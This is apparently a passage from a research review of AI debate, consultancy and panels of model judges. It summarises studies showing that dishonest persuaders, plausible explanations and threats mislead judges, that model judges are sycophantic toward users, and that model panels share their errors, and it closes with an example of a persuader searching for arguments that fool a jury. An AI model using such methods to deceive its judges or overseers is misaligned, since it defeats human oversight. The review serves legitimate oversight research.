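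The stronger advocate might have found better legal points or just presented its points better. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had copies of the same model argue against each other, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight tests, so the legal content made some difference. But the advantage was small, and only one of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own.

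A judge can score low without having sound views of its own. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, yet when it read a single argument against its original verdict, it switched in 82% of cases. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort switched in only 17%. GPT-5-nano probably seemed hard to persuade because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was stronger, so its verdicts were close to random.

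How the argument was presented to the judge also mattered. In one version of the single-argument test, the judge saw the case and the opposing argument in a new conversation. In another, a user replied to the judge's verdict with the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the large reasoning budget switched its verdict in 11% of cases in the first version and 55% in the second. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort switched less often in the second version, in 6% of cases compared with 19% in the first.

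### Confident wording, cited sources and unverified quotations

A confident tone doesn't seem to explain why current AI systems persuade people so well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems used fewer words that strengthen a claim and fewer words that hedge it than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead. However, they also cite an earlier experiment in which emphatic wording helped explain why a language model persuaded people better than paid human persuaders did.

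The closest evidence for model judges comes from a training experiment by Wells and colleagues. A critic learned to condemn every solution in emphatic language, and it became more persuasive to a weak judge. The content of its critiques changed along with their tone, so the effect of tone alone is unknown.

Evidence about cited authority is similarly indirect. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024), people rated their agreement with a claim about an emerging policy issue before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. Models wrote the arguments under four instructions. The most persuasive arguments overall came from an instruction that allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the sources from that of the facts and statistics.

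*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad et al., 2025) reports that model judges can also respond to the source attached to an answer. Its experiment and Anthropic's used different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether people or models give more weight to a cited authority.

People and models saw the same warnings about unverified quotations. Models sometimes ignored them, but Khan and colleagues did not repeat their label-switching test with people. In their analysis of human errors, an honest persuader's use of unverified quotes contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy and none in debate. These figures are of little help in estimating how often a dishonest persuader's unverified quotes fooled anyone.

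People judge claims poorly when the doubtful ones aren't marked. In the policy conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with opinion change as accurate ones. The coloured labels in the reading experiment may therefore have done much to protect the human judges.

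### A plausible explanation for a wrong answer

Model judges often read an answer with an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the explanation affects a judge's rating when the judge could check the answer without it. Each question was about an image, such as a chart or a medical scan. The judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

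The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation, which was a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or a deliberately persuasive argument that used one of 41 techniques. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and the table gives the averages for 14 model judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
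| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

All three kinds of explanation made the judges less likely to reject wrong answers, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain justifications. Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

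Explanations made judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (*d*′) from its general reluctance to accept an answer (*c*):

*d*′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

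The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. With the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. The explanations made judges more willing to say yes, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong.

A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this, because average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, which nearly made up for the loss.

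Even when a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted that answer in 36% to 39% of cases after reading a plausible explanation. Generic text with no real content changed the verdict in only 10% of cases. An explanation taken from a different question made judges more likely to reject the answer. The judges were therefore responding to the content of the explanations, at least enough to notice whether it supported the answer.

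Knowing the right answer helped the judges, but it didn't fully protect them. They could answer 93% of a separate set of 70 easy questions correctly by themselves, yet persuasive arguments still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

The effect of reading an explanation varied widely between models. The rate at which the eight open models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points, while the rate for four of the six commercial models fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. Telling models to be conservative, or to solve the problem before judging, improved rejection on average, but the conservative instruction slightly worsened one model's results.

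The most effective persuasive techniques also differed between judges. Three models rated how rhetorical each argument was, and across the 41 techniques these ratings were unrelated to how many wrong answers judges accepted. In one version of the test, packing an argument with information lowered rejection by 14.4 points, and threats lowered it by 15.2. The information technique came from research on political persuasion, where it works especially well on people. It had no such advantage with these models, though the test used questions about charts, which are very different from conversations about policy.

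Hwang and colleagues reported in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) that persuasive language can raise the scores that model graders give to wrong solutions.

Cai and colleagues had people rate the explanations for readability and coherence, so their study has no human rejection rate to compare with the models'. The closest human result is from Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, where a consultant with the wrong answer changed the minds of half the people who had been right. But those judges talked with the consultant and couldn't check its sources. A fair comparison would show people the same images, answers and explanations as the models.

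### Do people and models prefer the same arguments?

People and models might agree about which arguments are better even if they have different weaknesses. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested this on 631 opening speeches about controversial topics. Human experts had given 152 of them, and older automated systems had produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side. The researchers gave 23 models the same speeches and similar instructions.

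Some models agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, although some advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3, did relatively poorly. The stronger models also gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

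A developer who used a fixed pass mark would therefore get different results from people and models, even if both ranked the speeches in the same order. The strong agreement on ranking may also be partly due to the wide range of quality among the speeches. Judges can more easily agree that an expert's speech is better than GPT-2's than agree on which of two good speeches is better.

Five of the best model judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 higher than the human experts' speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so we don't know whether people would prefer them too. The original human ratings measured how good a speech was, and a listener can admire a speech without changing their mind.

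Anthropic's 2024 study measured how much arguments changed people's minds. The researchers tried to automate the experiment by having models read the arguments and report how their views shifted, but the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". They published no figure for the correlation. Anthropic suggests that the models may have favoured their own writing, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or lacked the understanding needed to judge persuasion. The models were from the Claude 3 generation or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

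The two studies' results may differ because rating an argument is different from being persuaded by it. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Model judges rated one of the two weaker debaters far above the other, but people were about equally accurate with both.

Models can show the same split between quality and persuasion. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, debaters won more often when they defended positions they already held. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones that contradicted the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence.

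One possible reason is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had opinions too. It usually favoured the same position on a question whoever defended it, with about 85% agreement across repeated debates. If the debaters mostly shared its opinions, they would have won more often when they argued for what they believed, even with weaker arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did not record the judge's opinions before the debates, so the experiment doesn't rule this out.

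## Do panels of judges resist persuasion better than one judge?

If different arguments mislead different judges, a persuader facing a panel that votes would have to mislead most of its members to win. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show theoretically that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In experiments, people who voted separately did somewhat better than single judges, but panels of models gained little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion among the judges rarely helped.

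### Voting removes only the mistakes that judges don't share

Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Three copies of a model that always give the same answer would be right only 70% of the time.

Most real panels are somewhere in between. Suppose a persuader has a weak case on 80 of 100 questions, and each judge has an 80% chance of answering those correctly. On the other 20, the persuader has a very misleading case, and each judge's chance is 30%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is now right only 76% of the time. On the 20 misleading questions, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to about 22%. A very large panel would get nearly all of those 20 wrong and so be right only about 80% of the time,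 whereas it would almost never be wrong if the judges' mistakes were unrelated.

### Models share many of their mistakes

Copies of one model have the same training and the same weaknesses, so an argument that fools one will usually fool the others. Different models also make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of *n* models provides:

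effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same ones. Ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had a correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Individually they were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

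Using models from different companies made little difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, though not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. This panel of 11 was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on the other (71.3% against 68.0%).

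A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

The models in these tests compared finished answers or answered questions directly, and nobody was trying to persuade them. A persuader that exploited a weakness shared by several models could make their errors even more similar.

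### People gained from voting but not from discussion

In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, four to eight people judged each question under each protocol, so the researchers could pool their verdicts afterwards. The best method added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. It raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which is about three to five more right answers on 47 questions.

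Some of this gain may have come from combining different debates as well as different judges. Judges of the same question read different transcripts, so pooling their judgments also made up for debates in which the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Khan and colleagues could not tell how much each effect contributed.

Pooling judgments also helped in consultancy, but under favourable conditions. Consultants argued for randomly varied sides, so most panels included people who had heard consultants defend opposite answers. A panel would lose this advantage if a real AI system gave every judge the same wrong answer.

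Carro and colleagues provide a stricter test, because every member of a panel had read the same debate. After collecting the data, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted.

| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The panels' gains from debate were both statistically significant (p = .028), but they don't show that a panel beats one person. The panels were drawn from a pool of 324 people, 58.6% of whom were right after the debate. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly how often the panels were right. Voting therefore seems to add about 4 points, or 7 with confidence weighting. With only 72 panels, a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

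The panels' 19-point gain also looks larger than it should because they started below 50%. At that level, voting makes a group less accurate than its members, as it did on the misleading questions in the invented example.

In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in text chats of two to four judges. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve the judges' accuracy, which was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. Seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one during the discussion, and six switched from wrong to right. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

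### Repeated votes and larger panels of models

Asking one model several times and taking the majority verdict can remove random mistakes. When Khan and colleagues did this with three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, its accuracy in judging debates rose by about 4 percentage points. More than three votes brought no further gain, presumably because the model made the remaining mistakes consistently.

In consultancy, repeated votes lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point, which is too small a difference to matter on 400 questions. The lack of any gain makes sense, because if a consultant can usually convince the model of a wrong answer, asking it again will usually produce the same answer.

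Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven models after assigning each model a true or false belief about the topic. Half the panels had one more model with the true belief than with the false belief, and the other half had the reverse. Panels that always followed their majority's belief would score 50% overall, so these results can't be compared with those of a model that has no assigned belief.

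| Panel | Change measured | Accuracy | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | Debate | 50.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
| Three copies, confidence-weighted vote | Debate | 52.5% → 55.3% | 1.0 |
| Three copies, free discussion | Discussion | 50.5% → 50.0% | 1.0 |
| Three copies, forced consensus | Discussion | 49.0% → 44.0% | .022 |
| Seven copies, free discussion | Discussion | 50.9% → 48.1% | .13 |
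| Three varied judges, free discussion | Discussion | 59.5% → 63.1% | .10 |
| Seven varied judges, free discussion | Discussion | 58.3% → 64.3% | .006 |

The copies were all Claude Sonnet 4, while the varied judges came from five models. The rows for free discussion show the accuracy of individual judges, and the other rows show the accuracy of the panel's decision.

Majority votes mostly matched the beliefs the researchers had assigned. After the debate, panels of three copies were right 95% of the time when most members had been assigned the true belief and 12% of the time when most had been assigned the false one.

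Increasing the panel from three to seven judges did not reliably improve the score under any method. With confidence weighting, seven judges had a higher final score (62.1%) than three (55.3%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .24), and the larger panels had already been ahead before the debate. Weighting let confident minorities win more often, which helped when the majority was wrong and hurt when it was right.

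The drop in accuracy after forced consensus is statistically significant, but part of it may come from the scoring. Carro and colleagues counted the roughly 16 of 386 panels that never agreed as wrong, and the number of correct decisions fell by only 19. A developer could discard questions on which the panel failed to agree, which would do less harm than accepting wrong answers.

### Outvoted judges tended to give way

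In free discussions among three copies of a model, judges who disagreed with the majority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences were significant (p < .001), which is good evidence that the models conformed.

Conforming would help if judges gave way mainly when they were wrong. The results pointed the other way:

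| Panel | Judges in a correct minority who gave way | Judges in a wrong minority who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of three copies, the correct minorities had even been slightly more confident than the wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers were more persuasive, or that judges with a false belief held to it more firmly. But the difference between correct and wrong minorities in these panels could be due to chance (p = .55), so it is weak evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

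The evidence that varied panels behave differently is stronger. With seven judges, the reversal of the pattern was significant (p < .001), as was the 8.9-point difference in gains from discussion between varied panels and copies. With three judges, neither result was significant.

It is unclear why the varied panels did better. The benefit could have come from using different models or from the personas the researchers gave these judges, which varied in religion, gender, political affiliation and other attributes. The false beliefs that judges were told to adopt also took hold least well in the varied panels, so they may have been easier to abandon.

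Half of the gain from discussion made up for a loss during the debate. Panels of seven varied judges scored 61.3% before the debate, 58.3% after it and 64.3% after the discussion, so they ended 3 points above where they started. Carro and colleagues did not test votes by varied panels, so a simple vote might have done as well as the discussion, or better.

### One person and two models

Another 105 people each joined a panel with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. One model had the true belief and the other had the false one. After the debate, each person entered a chat that already contained arguments from both models, without being told who had written them.

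| Judge | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the true belief | 64.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| People with the false belief | 33.3% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| All people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Models with the true belief | 83.7% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Models with the false belief | 22.1% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

People improved a little at each stage, but none of their gains was significant. During the discussion, nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it. The models' accuracy, averaged over both beliefs, rose from 53% to 66% during the debate, then fell to 56%. The rise was significant for models with the true belief (p = .041).

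The researchers had assigned each model a side to argue in the chat, so the models were not independent jurors, and the discussion was more like a second debate for the person. A better test of a mixed jury would let the models reach their own verdicts and then combine all three votes. Voting helps when jurors make different mistakes. People and models might do so, but this experiment did not measure how much their errors overlapped.

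### A persuader that can search for the panel's weaknesses

These results fit the prediction by Voudouris and colleagues that a majority vote preserves a bias most jurors share, and that adding jurors with the same bias won't help. They also fit the idea that diversity matters, though only the seven-judge discussions provide reliable evidence for it.

Voudouris and colleagues are most concerned about the worst case, in which a debater looks for whatever claims the jury will wrongly accept. In the experiments on panels, the debaters had fixed statements to defend and nobody trained them against the jury. An invented example shows what a search could do. Suppose that each of three judges would be fooled by one argument in ten, and that a persuader can test its arguments on them before choosing one:

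| Arguments the persuader can test | One judge, or three identical copies | Majority of three independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 16 | 81% | 37% |
| 160 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The percentages are the chances of finding at least one argument that works. An independent panel makes such an argument harder to find, but a persuader with enough attempts will still succeed. Three leading models would give less protection than an independent panel because their mistakes overlap.

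*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* comes closer to testing a group of verdicts against an optimised persuader. It builds on the 2018 experiment in which AI agents revealed parts of an image to a weak classifier. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed the same. But debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the same judge's verdicts on different random parts of the image.

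The judge's errors could partly cancel out because each verdict rested on different evidence that no persuader had chosen. A panel of copies of one model might therefore be more useful if each copy read a different random sample of the source material. This is possible only when the judges have access to the source.
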